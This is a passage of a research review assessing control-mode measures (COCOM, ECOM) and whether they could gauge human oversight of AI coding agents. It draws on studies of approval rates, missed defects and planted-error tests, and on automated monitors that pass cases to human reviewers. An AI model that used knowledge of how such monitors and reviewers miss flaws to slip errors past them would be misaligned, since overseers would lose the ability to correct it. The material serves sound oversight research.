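All the information arrives at the lowest level, but most decisions are made at higher levels. The equipment provides positions and readings, and the controller has to work out what they mean for the landing. Lundberg and Johansson contrast this with a prototype for managing drones over a city, in which a heat map shows congestion directly and the operator can set a limit on it, both at level 4. The automation then refuses some drones permission to take off. Perception, decision and action are all at that level, which makes the job look easy. But an operator who doubts the automation has to go to lower levels to find out which drones it refused and why.

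The score preserves the order of activities, which the published counts for the cockpit crews did not. It can also represent two aircraft as separate processes, so that an analyst doesn't mistake a glance at one for a response to the other.

The decision points are the least certain part, because nobody can see them. The controller's look at the radar could equally have been a check on the distance between two aircraft. Lundberg and Johansson raise this problem for an imagined machine that monitors the controller's eyes. Different tasks can involve very similar eye movements, so the machine might be unable to identify which task was under way. A human analyst has the same difficulty. Spoken clearances are more informative. Since a clearance requires a clear runway, an analyst who hears one can go back through the recording to find out whether the controller looked.

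Thinking aloud would be awkward here because controllers need to talk to the pilots. A researcher could instead replay the recording straight after the session and ask the controller to point out when they made each decision. Two analysts could also draw the score separately, before hearing the controller's version, and compare where they placed the points. They would probably agree on when the controller looked along the runway and disagree more about when the controller recognised that the aircraft was ready to land.

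Lundberg and Johansson present the framework as a way to describe control. They had not yet tried it in a complete design project or measured how long it takes to apply, and they expected analysts to need software for long episodes or ones with many simultaneous processes. The scores don't measure how good the control is, so a controller who examines the runway carefully could produce the same row of perception points as one who looks at a parked van without noticing it.

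## How reliable and valid the measures are

The table compares the main studies that assigned control modes or layers. An outside check is information the researchers compared with these labels but did not use to assign them.

| Study | Sample analysed | Unit coded | Interval | Source of the label | Agreement evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues | 24 teams of four | Team | One minute | Coder watching video | Correlation of 0.793 on three tapes | None |
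| Feigh and colleagues | 16 students | Person | Whole run, 3 to 18 minutes | Self-rating | No coders | Ranked solutions, workload ratings |
| Kim and colleagues | 37 players | Person | Four task levels over three sessions | Questionnaire | No coders | Scores from game logs |
| Lindbom and colleagues | Two groups of 11 fire officers | Team | Five minutes | Coder and group questionnaire | None | Instructors' opinions |
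| Rauffet and colleagues | 20 students | Person | Three or four minutes | Fuel levels | No coders | Heart rate, brain oxygen |
| Eriksson | 26 drivers | Group average | 20 seconds | Steering and lane position | No coders | None |
| Woltjer and colleagues, modes | Nine 747 crews | Crew and automation | One activity, such as managing the engines | Two raters' judgement | None published | Expert performance score |
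| Woltjer and colleagues, layers | Nine A330 crews | Single remark or action | As long as it lasted | Written coding scheme | None published | Expert anticipation score |

The gas network study is the only one in the table that reports a statistic for agreement between coders, but it did not test whether teams in higher modes performed better. The cockpit study compared coded modes with scored performance but reports no agreement statistic. So nobody has shown that the same set of coded labels is both consistent between coders and related to performance.

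Self-ratings need a different check, because a person may answer the same question differently on another day. Researchers could ask two differently worded questions about the same run and see whether the answers match.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Suppose two coders label the same hour of video like this:

| Minutes | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Opportunistic | Scrambled |
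| 30 | Tactical | Opportunistic |
| 10 | Strategic | Tactical |

Coder A's and coder B's labels always rise and fall together, and their Spearman correlation is 1, but the two coders never assign the same label at the same time. Coder A would report that the team was never in scrambled control, while coder B would report that it was in scrambled control for a third of the hour.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, starts from exact agreement and corrects it for chance:

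kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the coders always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. The chance agreement for one label is the product of the shares of minutes to which each coder gave it. Coder A used "opportunistic" for 1/3 of the minutes and coder B for 1/2, which gives 1/6. For "tactical", the shares are 1/2 and 1/6, which gives 1/12. Only one coder used each of the other labels, so total chance agreement is 1/6 + 1/12, or 0.25. The observed agreement is 0, so kappa is (0 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or −0.33.

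Kappa also shows when high agreement means little. Here are two other coders' labels for a different hour:

| | Coder D: tactical | Coder D: opportunistic |
|---|---|---|
| Coder C: tactical | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Coder C: opportunistic | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two coders agree on 48 of the 60 minutes, or 80%. But each codes 80% of the minutes as tactical, so they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.38. Of the 18 minutes that at least one coder calls opportunistic, both call 6 opportunistic.

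This situation should be common, because Hollnagel and Woods expected most performance to mix tactical and opportunistic control, as Lindbom and colleagues report. In an extreme case, a team stays in one mode throughout, as Group 2 did in the plane crash exercise. If two coders labelled every interval tactical, chance agreement would be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero. Such a session can't be used to test whether the coders can tell the modes apart.

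Weighted kappa gives partial credit when coders choose modes that are close together. If every step between modes counts the same, coders A and B score 0.10 instead of −0.33. Equal steps are an assumption, so researchers should also publish the full table of both coders' labels.

The correlation of 0.793 in the gas network study could occur with quite different rates of agreement between coders. Stanton and colleagues also reported a single figure for all three tapes. If one team mostly planned and another mostly panicked, two coders could agree on that difference and little else, yet still get a fairly high correlation.

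### Why neighbouring minutes count for less

The roughly 180 minutes on the three tapes are not independent tests of whether the coders agree, because two coders who agree that a team has begun to plan will probably agree about the next few minutes too. Teams changed mode about 12 times an hour, so three tapes would typically contain fewer than 40 separate stretches of control.

A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If r is the correlation between one minute's label and the next, and is the same for both coders, then:

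effective number of minutes = actual number × (1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

With an r of 0.8 (an invented figure), 180 minutes provide about as much information as 40 independent minutes. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation then widens from roughly 0.73–0.84 to 0.64–0.89. Even the wider interval is too narrow if some teams are harder to code than others, since only three teams were involved. Researchers could calculate kappa for each team separately, or double-code a few minutes from every tape instead of every minute from a few tapes.

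### Whether different measures give the same label

Good agreement between coders doesn't show that they were coding control modes. One way to check is to measure the mode in two unrelated ways and compare the labels. None of the studies discussed here reported how often two such measures matched. Paladugu and colleagues identified modes for both individuals and pairs in the same task, but that compares two units rather than two measures of the same unit.

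The fire command protocol comes closest, but Lindbom and colleagues published both the evaluator's marks and the questionnaire answers for only two intervals of Group 1's plane crash exercise. Taken separately, they give these labels:

| Interval | From observation alone | From the questionnaire alone |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes 25–30 | Opportunistic | Opportunistic |
| Minutes 30–35 | Tie between scrambled and tactical | Opportunistic |

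Three topics appear in both parts: information seeking, comparing alternatives and following procedures. The evaluator could not observe the comparison of alternatives in the second interval, which leaves five pairs of entries, four of which are compatible. In the other, the evaluator saw no information seeking in minutes 30 to 35, but the group said it had sought what it needed for the moment. Both may be right, because the group's answer covered a much longer period.

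Two intervals are far too few to support a conclusion, but the four sessions lasted about six hours, so they contained about 72 intervals. The researchers could have compared the two parts across all of these intervals without collecting more data.

None of the works discussed here is a critical review of COCOM or ECOM. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that empirical validation of COCOM's mechanisms was still limited. Woltjer and colleagues list 37 works that apply one or both models, and take this breadth as a reason to use such analyses in other safety-critical fields. These applications show that researchers find the models useful, but not that the models' labels are correct, because researchers who sort activity into four modes usually assume that the modes are a good way to sort it.

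Woltjer and colleagues note that Hollnagel now calls his Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method obsolete but still considers cognitive systems engineering relevant. His judgement is about which methods to use and does not test the control modes.

### Whether mode differs from workload and skill

If control mode were only workload or skill, researchers could use existing measures of those instead. The evidence on workload comes mainly from the airline rescheduling and fuel tank experiments, and their results are hard to combine. Rauffet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated how the four modes relate to workload, although Feigh and colleagues had done so 15 years earlier. The later experiment therefore did not repeat the earlier one's test.

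The fuel tank experiment also casts doubt on how to read the earlier result. Feigh and colleagues concluded that mode is more than a result of workload partly because effort ratings did not predict it in a linear regression, which fits a straight line. In the fuel tank experiment, however, brain oxygen was lowest in tactical control and higher in the modes on either side. If students rated their effort at 60 in scrambled control, 40 in opportunistic, 40 in tactical and 60 in strategic, effort would depend on mode, but with equal numbers of runs in each mode, the best-fitting straight line would be flat.

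In the airline experiment, students who reported changing mode during a run were also more frustrated than those who did not (p = 0.008), whether they had moved up or down. Control mode and frustration are evidently related, but they don't seem to be opposite ends of one scale. If they were, frustration should have been lower after a move up.

Skill is harder to rule out. In the air traffic game, players' control became more strategic as they gained experience, so a player who plans ahead may often just have had more practice. The cockpit labels may also reflect skill. In 30 pairings of the nine 747 crews, the two crews differed in mode on both the engines and the second approach. In 26 of these, the same crew had the higher mode on both activities. Perhaps the better crews were better at everything, or perhaps the raters formed an overall impression of each crew and applied it to both activities.

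The best evidence that mode isn't just skill is that some people change mode when their circumstances change. The airline students rated their control as more strategic when they had more time, and their skill can't have changed with the time limit. Crew 11 handled its engines opportunistically and its approach tactically or strategically. Rauffet and colleagues acknowledge that some of their students may have been inclined towards a particular mode, and want to repeat the experiment with experts such as pilots. If researchers also measured skill before the experiment, they could test whether a person's mode changes with the situation by more than their general ability would predict.

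### Whether mode predicts outcomes scored separately

The air traffic game provides the strongest evidence because it linked planful control to computer-generated scores. However, knowing their scores may have influenced the players' ratings. In the cockpit and fuel tank studies, the labels and the outcomes overlapped.

The airline experiment found no overall difference in results between control modes, but its six-point ranking of solutions may well have been too coarse to detect one. Even the time limit, which ranged from 3 to 18 minutes, had only a marginally significant effect on the ranking (p = 0.096).

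Unreliable labels would make such an effect harder still to find. In a standard model of measurement error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. Suppose mode and performance have a true correlation of 0.6, the mode labels have a reliability of 0.5, and the performance scores have a reliability of 0.8. A study would tend to find a correlation of about 0.38. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 52 people, compared with about 20 if both measures were perfectly reliable. Feigh and colleagues had 16 participants, although each did several runs. Agreement statistics are therefore useful even when a study finds no correlation, because readers can use them to judge whether it could have detected one.

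Another problem is that COCOM's prediction that the best mode is the one that fits the situation can be made to fit any result afterwards. If a planful team does badly, researchers can say it planned too much, and if a reactive team does badly, they can say it planned too little. The prediction is testable only if researchers write down, before the study starts, which mode should work best in each situation.

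### Whether a label means the same thing in different domains

Experienced fire officers were never clearly in strategic control, but the students in the fuel tank experiment were in it for 51 of 112 periods, or 46%. This is probably because "strategic" meant a tank with plenty of fuel in the students' study and a team that used every source of information in the fire officers' study, rather than because the students planned so much better.

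The definitions can change even within one industry, as the definitions of the cockpit layers did between the 747 and the A330. Woltjer and colleagues recommend adjusting the definitions and the number of layers for each new field. This makes the descriptions more relevant to the work, but a statement such as "pilots plan more than nurses" would then have no clear meaning.

Berglund's trial with healthcare teams shows that evaluators can apply the fire command protocol in a second field, but not that a medical team rated tactical has the same degree of control as a fire command staff rated tactical. Most purposes don't require ratings to be equivalent across fields. A hospital, for example, can check whether its training helps by comparing its own teams before and after, using one fixed definition.

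### Description or measurement

Cognitive systems engineers reply that a control mode is a way of describing what people and machines do together in a particular situation. Psychologists, by contrast, use terms such as "workload" for something inside a person, which a questionnaire or sensor can measure well or badly. Woltjer and colleagues explain that Hollnagel offered his models as an alternative to such constructs. Lindbom and colleagues say that the evaluator constructs the mode rather than observing it objectively. So there may be no true mode for two coders to find, and it would be a mistake to ask how accurately they found it.

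The reply is partly convincing. When a historian writes that a government "lost its grip" on a crisis, the description is good if it is faithful to the events and helps readers understand them, even though it doesn't estimate a hidden quantity. Stanton and colleagues likewise thought that looking at behaviour as a whole gave more insight than breaking it into small pieces.

An analyst's description of a crew can be wrong, whether or not control modes are hidden quantities. For example, an analyst might write that a crew acted without evaluating the engines when the recording shows a pilot reading out the engine values first. Coders can therefore test their agreement on specific claims, such as whether the crew compared two airports before choosing one, even if they regard the overall mode as an interpretation.

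And if evaluators construct the modes, agreement matters more, not less. A pilot whose career depends on an assessment needs to know that a different evaluator would have constructed the same one. How far the reply works depends on how people use the labels:

| Use | Is a careful description enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one flight or accident | Yes, if it quotes the record | A second analyst who looks for contrary evidence |
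| Discussing an exercise with the team | Usually | The team's own account |
| Comparing how long groups spend in each mode | No | Agreement between coders before they discuss their labels |
| Passing or failing a crew | No | Agreement on individual crews, and a link with outcomes |
| Switching on automatic help | No | Rates of false alarms and missed changes |
| Testing COCOM | No | Labels from coders who don't know the prediction |

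Several of the researchers want the measures used in ways that need more evidence. Lindbom and colleagues hoped that evaluators would assess teams in aviation, fire services and healthcare, and Woltjer and colleagues recommend their approach for assessing airline crews. Both groups are making claims about measurement, so the reply doesn't remove their need to show that the measurements are sound. The objection applies much less to their detailed accounts of what particular teams did.

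### A study that could settle the main doubts

A good first study would use a two-person version of the gas network, because partners have to talk and the software can calculate the cost of their decisions. Fifty pairs could each do four half-hour sessions, two with a tight deadline and two with a generous one. In one session of each kind, the players would also have to remember a string of digits, which adds mental load without taking much time. Researchers could then see whether control mode depends on the time available, mental load or both. A test beforehand would measure each player's skill.

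The researchers would cut three two-minute clips from every session, one each from before, during and after a sudden change in demand. Two coders would each label all 600 clips in random order, which would take about 20 hours of viewing per coder. They would not know the hypothesis, the deadline, the result or each other's labels. Each clip would come with a list of the pair's earlier commands, so that the coders could recognise an action that belonged to an earlier plan. Besides the overall mode, they would record simpler facts, such as whether the players had mentioned an alternative.

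Three other measures would come from elsewhere:

- The players would answer a questionnaire about their behaviour during each clip's two minutes, before learning how much the session had cost.
- In half the sessions, the experimenter would pause the game once and ask what the players would do if demand rose again. Someone who had not seen the video would score the answers.
- The software would check whether the players had prepared a second supply of gas before they needed it.

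Taking clips from different sessions would largely avoid the problem of neighbouring minutes. Suppose the coders agreed on 75% of the 200 clips from the middle of the sessions and would agree on 35% by chance. Kappa would be 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.71, though this interval would be slightly too narrow because each pair contributes four sessions. If the clips were equivalent to only 40 independent ones, the interval would be 0.41 to 0.82.

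The outcome would be the total cost of changes in gas flow plus a penalty for pressures outside the limits, under a formula fixed in advance. Before the first session, the researchers would publish which mode they expected to work best under each deadline. They would then test whether adding the mode to skill, workload and the deadline improved predictions of this outcome for pairs left out of the calculation.

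If the coders disagreed about modes but agreed about the simpler facts, researchers should keep the facts and stop scoring the modes. If the coders agreed with each other but not with the players, the labels would probably reflect how orderly a team looks from outside. If all the measures agreed but the mode added nothing beyond skill and workload, it might still be a convenient description, but researchers would have little reason to measure it separately. The results would support COCOM most strongly if the measures agreed and the expected modes led to lower costs under both deadlines.

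One such experiment would cover only one task, so the researchers would need to repeat it in a different field, for example with fire command teams. They would need to write the new coding rules before seeing the recordings. New coders would work from the written rules alone, because people who had helped write the rules might agree for reasons not written in them.

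## Whether the measures could assess human oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human input. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, edits its files, runs commands and tests the result, while a person watches, approves, interrupts or does something else. Hollnagel's models look easy to apply here, because the person and the agent form a joint cognitive system and the agent logs nearly everything it does. But employers and regulators usually want to know whether the person would catch the agent's mistakes, which is a narrower question than how well the pair controls the work.

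### What oversight quality requires

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. CADE's news report *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and lifts.

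Article 14 describes what people must be enabled to do, but sets no test of whether they do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by its results and call it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Serious harm is rare, though, so few organisations will see enough of it to compare two supervisors. Gaube and colleagues also list the conditions that must be met first. The relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to intervene while intervention is still feasible. Oversight quality, in these terms, is how well a person understands an AI agent's work, notices problems and corrects them in time.

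Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, which is close to the cycle behind COCOM, but no known study applies COCOM or ECOM to people supervising AI agents. The nearest work shares some of the ideas. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents a framework that treats a person and an AI system as two cognitive agents in one joint cognitive system, with the person leading. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* offers planning guidelines for teams of people and agents, and treats time pressure, stress and the timing of decisions as central.

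### What companies already record

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published two sets of figures on how people supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

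Anthropic thinks that experienced users have switched from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the log records only that someone interrupted, so a vigilant user and an impatient one can produce the same entry. When Claude classified the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

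The second set of figures comes from a direct test of approvals. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a harmless request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published overlaps imply that 110 commands, about one in ten, would have got past both the tester and auto mode.

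Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, this apparent growth in inattention comes from comparing different people. Unless Anthropic chose the command's position at random, testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects, and Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands. The company used the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default on several plans.

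That decision affects future measurement too. Where auto mode is on, the agent asks for few approvals, so researchers have few to code.

### What user studies record

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came closer to measuring oversight quality. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

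Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made extra checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
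| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Nearly everyone did some checking, so counting checks would not have separated good oversight from bad. Confidence ratings were no more useful, since in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time looked more useful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they did not, and a larger share of the longer tasks passed without typing (62% compared with 43%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading and thinking during these pauses. But a person who finds a defect then has to ask for a correction, wait for it and test it, so some of the extra time may be a result of good oversight rather than an early sign of it. Gaze, heart and breathing measures did not reliably indicate who would succeed.

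People also miss errors when they check an agent's account of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a computer-use agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants thought aloud as they worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items as added to a shopping basket, although the basket held only two. The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

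Developers' descriptions of their work help explain such results. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large company, and found that oversight includes setting limits in advance and planning with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the result. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, a habit that can let silent defects go unnoticed. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 people, found that experienced developers planned carefully and supervised actively but did not always read the code. Most of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding.

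### A hypothetical half-hour with a coding agent

The four control layers might apply to work with a coding agent as follows. Targeting would be deciding what the change must achieve and what it must not break. Monitoring would be comparing the work with the plan and revising the plan. Regulating would be carrying out the plan through specific instructions, approvals and tests. Tracking would be making the individual edits, most of which the agent does.

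In the following invented session, Maya is adding text messages for reminders and cancellations to a clinic's booking system, and she has to show the clinic the result in half an hour. She thinks aloud, and the agent asks permission before it runs a command.

| Minutes | Log events | Maya's remarks | Layer she attends to | Likely mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Rejects the agent's first plan and adds two requirements | "Some patients have refused texts. And if the text service goes down, we need to fall back on email." | Targeting, monitoring | Strategic |
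| 5–10 | Opens two changed files and approves three commands after 20 to 40 seconds each | "That's step two. It should do the scheduler next." | Monitoring, regulating | Tactical |
| 10–15 | Approves seven commands within two seconds each and opens no files | "Yes. Yes. Fine." | Regulating, perhaps monitoring | Tactical or opportunistic |
| 15–20 | A test fails, and she pastes the error message back three times with "fix this" | "Red again. Just make it pass." | Regulating | Opportunistic |
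| 20–25 | The clinic calls early. She stops the agent, undoes a change, restores it, then edits a settings file and undoes that | "No, wait. Which version is this?" | Tracking | Scrambled |
| 25–30 | Goes back to the last working version, drops cancellations and tests a patient who has refused texts | "I'll show them reminders. Cancellations can wait." | Targeting, regulating | Tactical |

Two careful coders could disagree about minutes 10 to 15, because Hollnagel and Woods's parameters support coding Maya's control as either tactical or opportunistic. All seven commands run tests from the plan that Maya has already approved. One coder might choose tactical, reasoning that she knew what was coming and that her quick approvals follow from the plan. The other might see no sign that she evaluated anything, conclude that she is acting from habit, and choose opportunistic.

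More evidence might settle the question. If an eighth command was unrelated to the plan and Maya approved it just as quickly, the second coder would probably be right. A researcher could also pause the session and ask Maya what the agent was testing.

If the agent had scheduled the reminders in the wrong time zone at minute 12, some patients would have been due to get a text at three in the morning. Even if the tests didn't cover this and Maya never noticed, her last five minutes would still deserve the label "tactical", because she reconsidered the goal, chose a sensible version to show and tested a known risk. The label describes how she decided what to do, so an employer would be wrong to take it as proof that her oversight was good.

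### When nobody speaks or types

Maya's remarks make her session unusually easy to code. Most people are silent while they work with an agent, often for long stretches, because the agent is doing the work.

An agent's log may not show what a developer is doing while giving the agent no input. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's model of supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns. The developers' accounts led them to separate monitoring from waiting. A developer who monitors reads the agent's reasoning and watches its changes, while one who waits turns to something else. One participant used the wait to plan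 the next piece of work, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

Recording the whole screen would show the YouTube video, but not whether someone staring at the code was planning. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) similarly notes that a screen recording may show that a developer ran a test but not what the developer understood from it. Think-aloud helps, but Park and colleagues prompted participants who stayed silent for long, which may have returned their attention to the agent. Occasional questions about what the agent will do next would interrupt the session less often. With either method, the people coding the sessions need a "cannot tell" label.

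A developer who has set firm limits and will review the result thoroughly may have good reason to ignore the agent for ten minutes, so waiting isn't necessarily a lapse in oversight. Researchers who coded only the period when the agent was running would miss both the limits and the review.

### When approval is quick

Quick approval may reflect knowledge or habit, as in Maya's third interval. Mouse-click timing failed in the airline experiment, which suggests that approval speed is not a reliable way to tell the two apart.

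Some approvals leave no event in the log. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission prompt. Such a rule may come from careful thought about which actions are safe, in which case one decision at a higher layer replaces hundreds at a lower one. But most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. To judge the oversight, a researcher coding the session would need to examine the rule and why the person wrote it, perhaps weeks earlier.

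### When the agent is good at its job

A capable agent can produce good work for someone who supervises it badly. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have learned to intervene at better moments, or the agent may have needed them less, and researchers can't tell which from the outcome of the work. The fuel tank experiment has a similar problem, because researchers who infer control from performance would credit the supervisor with the agent's skill.

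Treating the pair as one joint cognitive system makes this worse. An agent that writes a plan, lists the risks and checks each step will make the pair look tactical or even strategic, even if its supervisor is asleep. That label may fit the pair, but Article 14 is about the person. Researchers who want to assess oversight should therefore label the person separately and record who made each decision, which the Joint Control Framework allows.

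The five-minute interval also needs rethinking. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% took over 45 minutes, so five minutes might include several turns or a small part of one. Many developers also move between several agents while they wait, and may be planning ahead with one while reacting to another, much as the cockpit crew handled its engines and its approach in different modes. Each agent would therefore need its own record of the developer's control mode.

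### Planting errors to test the labels

Despite these objections, control modes could still be useful for assessing oversight. A mode label is at best a prediction about whether the person will notice something wrong, and researchers could test that prediction by planting errors in the agent's work.

One team would prepare realistic errors and clean versions of the same tasks, then insert them into sessions at random points. Two coders would label the person's mode and layer from the five minutes before each point, without knowing which sessions contained an error. Their recording would have to stop at that point so that the label couldn't depend on how the person handled the error. If a final review gave the person another chance to notice the error, the coders would also need to label the mode and layer just before that review.

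A separate team, without seeing the labels, would then record whether the person noticed the error, whether they corrected it, and how long each step took.

Noticing errors and correcting them need separate scores because people often notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for the wrong ratings and 3.85 for the correct ones. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. From revisions alone, a researcher would have concluded that the experts noticed almost none of the errors.

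The scorers also have to count false alarms, since a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors noticed) − z(share of clean work wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose two supervisors each notice 60% of errors, but one flags 10% of clean work and the other 30%. Their d′ scores are 1.53 and 0.78, so the first is much better at telling faulty work from sound work.

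Such a study would have to be large. In an example from Gan and Gan, 100 faulty and 100 clean cases give a d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. If researchers compared tactical with opportunistic supervisors using that many cases for each, they would need 400 cases, and the difference in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.35. The difference would have to be roughly 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Scrambled control may be too rare to test at all unless the experimenters create it with tight deadlines.

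The researchers would also need to allow for skill and the difficulty of the errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. If skilled programmers also plan more, a "tactical" label would predict detection without adding anything to what a simple programming test shows. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success.

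Planted errors can change how people supervise. Four of the six tasks in that experiment contained a defect, far more than most supervisors would expect at work. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. After the researchers showed them their results, they resolved 18 of 35 in the second, and one participant reported starting to suspect a trap. Visible failures may have had a briefer effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Still, researchers would do better to plant few errors and withhold the results until the end.

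### Why not simply count the errors people catch?

An organisation can test whether its supervisors catch errors without measuring control modes, by planting errors and counting how many they catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this kind of test for companies that use AI agents in their own research, where automated monitors check the agents and pass suspicious cases to people. Less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. The test would measure what share of planted flaws gets past both the monitors and the reviewers, and how long it takes to flag, review and fix a problem. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has published a comparable test of those reviewers.

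Counting the agent's errors that a supervisor catches is closer to what Article 14 requires than any mode label, and easier to check. Its main limit is that it works only where someone knows the right answer. In ordinary work nobody has a list of the agent's errors, and an organisation can't plant errors in every session. If the study above showed that opportunistic supervisors miss far more errors than equally skilled tactical ones, coders could use the labels to decide which real sessions to review a second time.

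The labels might also suggest a remedy. A supervisor who misses errors in scrambled control probably needs more time, or an agent that pauses. One who misses them in opportunistic control may have plenty of time but need a reason to look back at the plan. But the simpler record that Dissanayake and colleagues kept of where each attempt ended can already be used to choose a remedy. The largest group of failures came from people who made only general checks, so they needed help working out what to test. Two coders agreed on 75% of a sample of the messages and test code behind that record. The researchers also report a weighted kappa of 0.63, which is hard to interpret because requests to explain, test or correct code have no obvious order. Control modes would have to predict error detection better than such plain descriptions to justify the extra work of coding them.

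Control layers have a clearer use, because they can guide the choice of errors to plant. In Maya's session, the researchers might use these:

| Layer | Planted error | How Maya could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The plan leaves out patients who have refused texts | Comparing the plan with the clinic's needs |
| Monitoring | The agent reports that the email fallback is finished, but never wrote it | Comparing progress with the plan |
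| Regulating | The agent asks to run a test on the live patient database | Reading the command before approving it |
| Tracking | One line of code uses the wrong time zone | Reading the code or testing a patient abroad |

ECOM suggests that people should be better at catching errors on the layer they are attending to. If so, a supervisor could often catch dangerous commands but miss plans that leave something out, and a test with only one kind of error would be misleading. Coders could also check whether noticing a problem in the code led someone to change the plan. The cockpit researchers thought this kind of movement between layers was important.

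Anthropic's figures are weak evidence of such a difference, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Users may check plans more carefully. Or plans may need changing more often, because sensible people can want different things from the same program, while most commands are routine. Planting equally serious errors in plans and commands would separate these explanations.
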